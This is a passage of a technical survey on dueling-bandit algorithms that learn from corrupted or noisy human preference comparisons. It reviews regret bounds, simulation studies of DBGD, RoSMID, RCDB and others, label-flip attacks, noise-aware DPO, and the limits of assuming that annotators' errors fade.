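The 2026 results of Lu and colleagues give a partial positive answer, although their paper isn't about corruption. Their algorithms handle a utility function that changes every round, as long as the whole sequence is fixed beforehand. For smooth, strongly concave utilities, the average shortfall of the two options shown, summed over all T rounds, exceeds that of any fixed setting by at most about √T. This guarantee can be applied to the user's mistaken view of the options.

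Let the true utility be u, and suppose that in round t the user acts as if it were u + e_t, where e_t is the error in judging each setting. The algorithm's regret measured by these mistaken utilities is at most about √T, even in comparison with the truly best setting a*. Switching back to true utilities adds e_t(a) − e_t(a*) for each setting a shown. That difference can't exceed the largest shift on any pair in round t. If C is the sum of these largest shifts, the true regret is at most of order

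√T + C,

up to logarithms and factors of d, and the algorithm doesn't need to know C. Saha and Gaillard use the same kind of conversion from corrupted to true regret for separate options. For general concave utility the bound becomes T^(3/4) + C, compared with T^(3/4) + T^(1/4)·C for DBGD.

For example, a user's idea of the right formality may change from round to round. If the best setting is θ but the user judges drafts in round t as if it were θ_t, the perceived utility of setting a is θ_t·a − ½a², which has the same smoothness and curvature as the true utility. When settings range from −1 to 1, the largest shift in that round is 2|θ_t − θ|, and the changes add at most the sum of these amounts to the average regret.

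The conditions exclude many other errors. The perceived utility must stay smooth and strongly concave, with its slope within a fixed limit. In the example that moved DBGD's dial from one end to the other, settings 0.032 apart seemed to differ by a full unit, which would require a slope of about 31. The errors also can't depend on what the assistant has shown so far, so the result doesn't cover users who learn from the drafts they see. It is still unknown whether an agnostic algorithm can reach √T + C for these users or for a weak adversary who reacts to earlier rounds.

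## What simulations and human data show

The bounds so far describe worst cases and often leave out large constants, so they are a poor guide to how an algorithm performs on an ordinary run. Cheng et al. and Di et al. both tested this with simulated users instead of people. Evidence about real comparisons comes mostly from work on fine-tuning language models and is relevant to only some of the assumptions behind the bounds.

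### Gradient methods with a simulated user

Cheng and colleagues simulate 100,000 rounds with a logistic link and a user whose utility for an option a, described by five features, is u(a) = θ·a − ½‖a‖². The options fill a ball of radius 10 and θ lies on its surface, so the best option has utility 50 and the worst −150. They run each setting five times with different random seeds.

The tests compare DBGD and RoSMID with Doubler and Sparring, two methods by Ailon and colleagues. Doubler lets an ordinary bandit algorithm choose one of the two options, and Sparring has two such algorithms choose one each, as Versatile-DB does. In these tests, both use a bandit gradient algorithm.

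The corruption takes two forms. In one, the user picks the worse option of every pair for the first C rounds and then answers honestly. In the other, errors fade at a rate set by ρ, and each shift favors the worse option. These shifts have a scale of 20 units, a tenth of the utility range.

When RoSMID was given ρ, its regret grew more slowly than T^ρ in tests with ρ from 0.5 up to 1, judging by fitted growth rates. When the corruption was unknown, DBGD at α = ¼ and RoSMID at α = ½ had fitted growth rates below 1 for C up to T^0.75, or about 5,600 rounds. RoSMID had the lowest regret and Doubler the highest. Sparring did about as well as DBGD, although it has no proven guarantee in this setting.

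Further runs used values of α that tolerate more corruption but increase regret when there is none. The theory allows corruption up to order T^0.95 with cautious settings (α = 0.05 for DBGD and 0.9 for RoSMID) and up to order T^0.9 with faster settings (α = 0.1 and 0.8). The table gives the fitted growth rates when the user picks the worse option for the first T^ρ rounds. For the two gradient methods, each cell lists the lower rate first.

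| ρ | Corrupted rounds | DBGD and RoSMID, cautious | DBGD and RoSMID, faster | Sparring | Doubler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 316 | 0.09 and 0.89 | 0.03 and 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 10,000 | 0.18 and 0.90 | 0.43 and 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 56,234 | 0.88 and 0.99 | 1.00 and 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.01 |

At ρ = 0.95, the gradient methods reach linear regret with the faster settings, as the theory predicts. With the cautious settings, the higher rate is 0.99, which is too close to 1 to distinguish with five runs. Doubler's regret is nearly linear even when only 0.3% of the rounds are corrupted, so corruption is probably not the main cause. Cheng and colleagues point out that Doubler's guarantee requires a linear link function.

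The theorems measure C in units of utility, but for this attack C is the number of rounds attacked. Under the logistic link, no finite shift in utility makes a user pick the worse option every time, so the attack is stronger than its C suggests. However, the simulated user is easy to learn from, because the search starts at the center of the ball, where an option one unit closer to the best is worth 9.5 more. An honest user picks that option 99.99% of the time.

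### What the fitted rates measure

To estimate how fast regret grows, Cheng and colleagues plot total regret against the round number on logarithmic scales and fit a straight line to the last 1% of rounds. The plot's slope equals the current regret per round divided by the average regret per round so far, so a slope of 0.5 means the current regret per round is half the average.

A low slope can go with high regret. Suppose two algorithms are both losing 0.02 per round after 100,000 rounds, but one has a total regret of 4,000 and the other 20,000. Their slopes are 0.5 and 0.1, so the algorithm with five times the regret has the lower slope.

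In the tests that corrupt the first C rounds, every answer in the last 1% of rounds is honest, even at ρ = 0.95, so the slopes measure how well an algorithm has recovered by then, not how much regret the corruption caused. The regret bounds describe how total regret changes when T changes and the algorithm's settings change with it, so checking them requires runs of several lengths.

Only one test seems to match the theory almost exactly. To check that DBGD's clean regret can grow like T^(3/4), Cheng and colleagues ran it 50 times on a linear problem with two features and honest answers. The fitted slope was 0.76. But DBGD keeps its comparison distance fixed during a run, so its loss per round never falls to zero, and the slope would drift toward 1 if the run continued. The value near 0.75 at round 100,000 may therefore be partly a coincidence. The lower bound has a proof, so it doesn't depend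 on this test.

Small numbers of runs also miss rare failures. If an algorithm failed badly in one run out of twenty, five runs would all look fine 77% of the time.

### Songs from a real catalog

The 2024 version of the paper also includes a test with data on about 170,000 Spotify songs, each described by 15 features. Cheng and colleagues sorted the songs into five clusters and created one simulated user for each, whose ideal song is the average of the cluster. A song's utility is its cosine similarity to this ideal (how closely the two lists of features point in the same direction), rescaled to run from −100 to 100. The songs are real, but formulas generate the preferences, the choices and the fading errors.

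DBGD behaved as the theory predicts, although a catalog of separate songs violates its assumption of a continuous range. Sparring's regret hardly changed with ρ. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because the songs it compared were easy to tell apart even with errors. The scale of the utilities may contribute, because a difference of only 0.05 in similarity becomes 5 units of utility, enough for an honest user to pick the better song 99.3% of the time.

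They also tried Versatile-DB on a random sample of 2,000 songs with two simulated users. A run of 100 rounds took about 20 hours of processor time, and DBGD had lower regret at every ρ they tested.

Neither result is strong evidence against Versatile-DB, because 100 rounds are too few for it to learn much about 2,000 songs. It can show at most 200 of them and, unlike DBGD, can't use features to learn about the rest. Its regret guarantee of 4√(KT) + 1 is about 1,790 here, far more than the largest regret possible in 100 rounds.

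The running time works out to 12 minutes per round, so a run of 100,000 rounds would take more than two years. Each update only requires finding one number x that makes 2,000 probabilities add up to 1, which bisection can do in a fraction of a second. The delay probably comes from how the test solved for x, not from the method itself.

### Four attacks on RCDB

Di and colleagues test RCDB with linear utility, five features, 32 options and a logistic link. They average the regret over ten runs of T = 2,000 rounds each. The adversary follows one of four rules and may flip 45 answers, which is √T rounded up and about 2% of the total.

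- The greedy attack flips the first 45 answers.
- The random attack flips each answer with a fixed probability until the budget runs out.
- The adversarial attack flips an answer only if the user picked the truly better option.
- The misleading attack chooses one inferior option and makes it win its duels.

The first two ignore which options the learner shows, so Di and colleagues call them weak. The other two use that information.

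RCDB had lower regret than the three other methods under all four attacks. MaxInP compares the most informative pair among options that could still be best. CoLSTIM compares the apparent best option with its strongest challenger. MaxPairUCB chooses pairs as RCDB does but gives every answer full weight. CoLSTIM came closest to RCDB under the two weak attacks but was the most vulnerable to the misleading attack. The adversarial attack raised regret significantly because every answer the learners received at the start was wrong.

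The comparison with MaxPairUCB is the most informative because the weights are the main difference between it and RCDB. Di and colleagues tuned the other methods separately for each attack, which favors those methods. RCDB's settings depended only on C, but it was given the correct value of C, an advantage a real system would rarely have. A harder test would set RCDB's tolerance below the true C, where its guarantee no longer holds.

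A second experiment used the greedy attack and raised the number of flips, C, from 20 to 200 in steps of 20. RCDB's regret grew roughly in proportion to C, as its upper bound does, and stayed well below that of the other methods. However, the greedy attack flips the answers to which RCDB gives the least weight. With the theorem's settings, a first duel between two opposite options would get a weight of about 0.09.

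The size of the regret doesn't test the bound either. Utility differences can reach 4 in this setup, so 1/κ is about 57 and the bound is about 25,000 before constants and logarithms. That is more than the maximum possible regret, which is 8 per round, or 16,000 in total.

None of the four rules is the worst case. In the lower bound, the adversary leaves most duels alone and flips only those that involve the best option. The adversarial attack instead uses its budget on the first duels, whichever options the learner shows. If the better option wins three quarters of these early duels, the attack uses all 45 flips in about 60 rounds, and the learner has more than 1,900 uncorrupted rounds to recover.

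### Wrong answers in real comparisons

In real data the first difficulty is deciding which answers are wrong. Two people who agree completely about the quality of two drafts can still choose differently, because the link function includes random choice. If each picks the better draft with probability 0.75, they give the same answer only

0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%

of the time. The figure is the same for one person who judges the pair twice without remembering the first answer. It would also be 62.5% if people always recognized the better draft but a faulty button reversed a quarter of their answers. An agreement rate therefore can't be turned into a flip rate without an assumption about how reliably people choose when nothing goes wrong.

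Asking the same person twice helps separate random choice from differences in taste. Suppose half of a large group picks draft A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. A person asked twice gives the same answer 70% of the time on average, while two people chosen at random agree only 52% of the time. The difference comes from taste, and a learner that treats the group as one user would wrongly count it as noise. A bias that everyone shares doesn't show up in either figure, since annotators who all overrate long letters may agree with each other very well.

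In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that errors in preference data depend on what people are comparing. Earlier robust versions of DPO, the fine-tuning method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons, often assume a single flip rate for the whole dataset. Xu and colleagues instead give each pair its own flip probability and estimate it from three features: the length of the responses, how predictable the text is to a language model, and how strongly the model in training prefers one response. They expect more mistakes on long or convoluted responses because these take more effort to judge.

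Within each pair, these errors act like random flips, but the flip rate differs from pair to pair. As long as ε stays below ½, the option in a pair that would win most duels without errors also wins most recorded duels. An algorithm that only needs to know which option in each pair wins more often, such as Versatile-DB, can therefore still find the best option.

However, an algorithm that fits utilities can go wrong. Suppose the writing assistant compares two drafts with a standard letter. The long draft beats it 80% of the time and the short draft 73% of the time, so under the logistic link the long draft would beat the short one about 60% of the time. If random errors flip people's answers in 30% of the duels with the long draft and 5% of those with the short one, the recorded win rates are 62% and 71%, and the short draft looks better. The errors lower the long draft's apparent utility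 by about 0.9 units, and collecting more answers of the same kind won't correct this.

The method of Xu and colleagues corrects for this by giving doubtful labels less influence on training. For example, if the model puts the chance that the recorded winner is better at 10%, ordinary DPO gives the label a weight of 0.9. With an estimated flip probability of 0.3, the weight falls to about 0.11, and with a flip probability above 0.5, the method treats the label as reversed. Unlike RCDB's weights, these depend on the answer, because they use the model's current estimate of which response is better. A model that has already learned something false could therefore discount the honest labels that contradict it. The correction also needs good estimates of ε, which can't be worked out from the recorded rate alone. A recorded rate of 62% fits a true rate of 80% with ε = 0.3 just as well as a true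 rate of 62% with no flips.

Deliberate flipping is a particular concern on public sites that rank language models by visitors' votes. A visitor who recognizes which model wrote a response can vote for it regardless of quality, and so acts as a strong adversary. Suppose a site has collected a million votes, and one model appears in 20,000 of the comparisons and wins half. Reversing 400 of its losses raises its win rate to 52%, which could move it past close rivals. Those 400 votes are 0.04% of the total and fewer than √T, which is 1,000.

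The table sorts these sources of error by their effect on a learner.

| Source of wrong answers | Kind of error | How the total grows | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips at a constant rate | Random noise | In proportion to T | Slower learning, same best option |
| Pairs that are hard to judge | Random noise at uneven rates | In proportion to T | Fitted utilities can be wrong |
| A shared taste for length | Systematic bias | In proportion to T | More answers don't help |
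| Unfamiliarity with the options | Systematic bias that fades | Like T^ρ, if the premise holds | Hides small differences |
| Organized voting | Deliberate flipping | As the attacker chooses | A few flips can change a ranking |

### Do people's errors fade?

The behavioral studies that Cheng and colleagues cite for this premise examine how people balance exploring new options against choosing familiar ones, and the recommender models they cite simply assume that errors shrink. Their paper reports no measured value of ρ, and its simulations use a range of values.

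It's plausible that people get better at judging an unfamiliar kind of letter, but the definition of ρ-imperfect feedback requires much more than that. Their errors must keep shrinking toward zero for the whole run. Suppose a user's errors fade like 1/√t but a permanent misperception of 0.01 units remains. After t rounds, the fading part adds up to about 2√t and the permanent part to 0.01t, so the permanent part is larger after 40,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, the permanent part adds up to 10,000 units and the fading part to about 2,000.

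Such a small bias would be very hard to rule out, because it changes a winning probability by at most a quarter of a percentage point, and detecting that at three standard errors takes about 360,000 answers. A study of a few hundred choices could show that errors fall at first, but not that they keep falling. But the practical harm is small, since the learner loses about 0.01 units per round when a difference of 0.01 units is hidden.

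Fatigue can offset the benefits of experience. One person would need about 278 hours to make 100,000 comparisons at ten seconds each. If attention declines over a long session, errors may rise again after an initial improvement, but RoSMID's analysis requires them to be small in the late rounds. Xu and colleagues expect the effort of reading long responses to cause mistakes, and practice doesn't remove that effort. Changes in taste cause a similar problem, because a learner that assumes fixed preferences treats them as new errors.

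Large preference datasets usually combine answers from many people, which may be the most serious difficulty for the premise. Suppose 10,000 people answer 100 questions each, and each person's errors shrink like 1/√n, where n is the number of questions that person has answered. Each person's errors then add up to about 19, and everyone's together to about 186,000. If one person answered all million questions, the total would be only about 2,000. With a fixed number of questions per person, the total grows in proportion to T however quickly each person learns. The corruption budget adds up the absolute sizes of the errors, so it stays the same even if different people's errors partly cancel.

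The premise therefore fits a personal assistant with one long-term user better than a pool of annotators. One could test it directly by showing the same pairs to people with different amounts of experience. Errors after 10,000 comparisons should be a tenth as large as after 100 if ρ is 0.5, and about a third as large if ρ is 0.75.

### How much a given share of errors matters

In RCDB's worst-case bound, the corruption term exceeds the learning term once more than √T answers are flipped over T rounds. For 100,000 rounds, that threshold is about 316 flips, or 0.3% of the answers. An error rate of 5% would produce 5,000 wrong answers, about 16 times as many.

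The table compares the worst-case bound with the bound for random flips, for five features and 100,000 rounds. As before, it leaves out constants, logarithms and the common factor 1/κ. The last column assumes that the learner knows the flip rate p and uses the correspondingly flatter link function, which divides the learning term by 1 − 2p.

| Share of wrong answers | Wrong answers | Multiple of √T | Bound if an adversary chooses them | Bound if they are random |
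|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1,580 | 1,580 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 3.2 | 6,580 | 1,610 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 16 | 26,600 | 1,760 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 32 | 51,600 | 1,980 |

An adversary who corrupts 5% of the answers multiplies the regret bound by about 17. Flipping 5% at random raises it by only 11% and leaves the better option ahead in every comparison. When most wrong answers are random mistakes, counting them all toward C greatly overstates the harm and would lead to setting RCDB's tolerance too high.

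The last column is optimistic if the learner doesn't correct for the flips. With 5% random flips, an option that should win 99.75% of its duels wins only 94.8% of them. A learner that fits the ordinary logistic curve would estimate the utility difference as 2.9 instead of 6.

Random flips can also harm fine-tuning on a fixed dataset more than the table suggests. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which a 10% increase in the flip rate could lower alignment performance, measured by how often the trained model's responses win comparisons, by 30%. An online learner can make up for random flips by collecting more comparisons, about 56% more at p = 0.1, but this isn't possible when the dataset is fixed.
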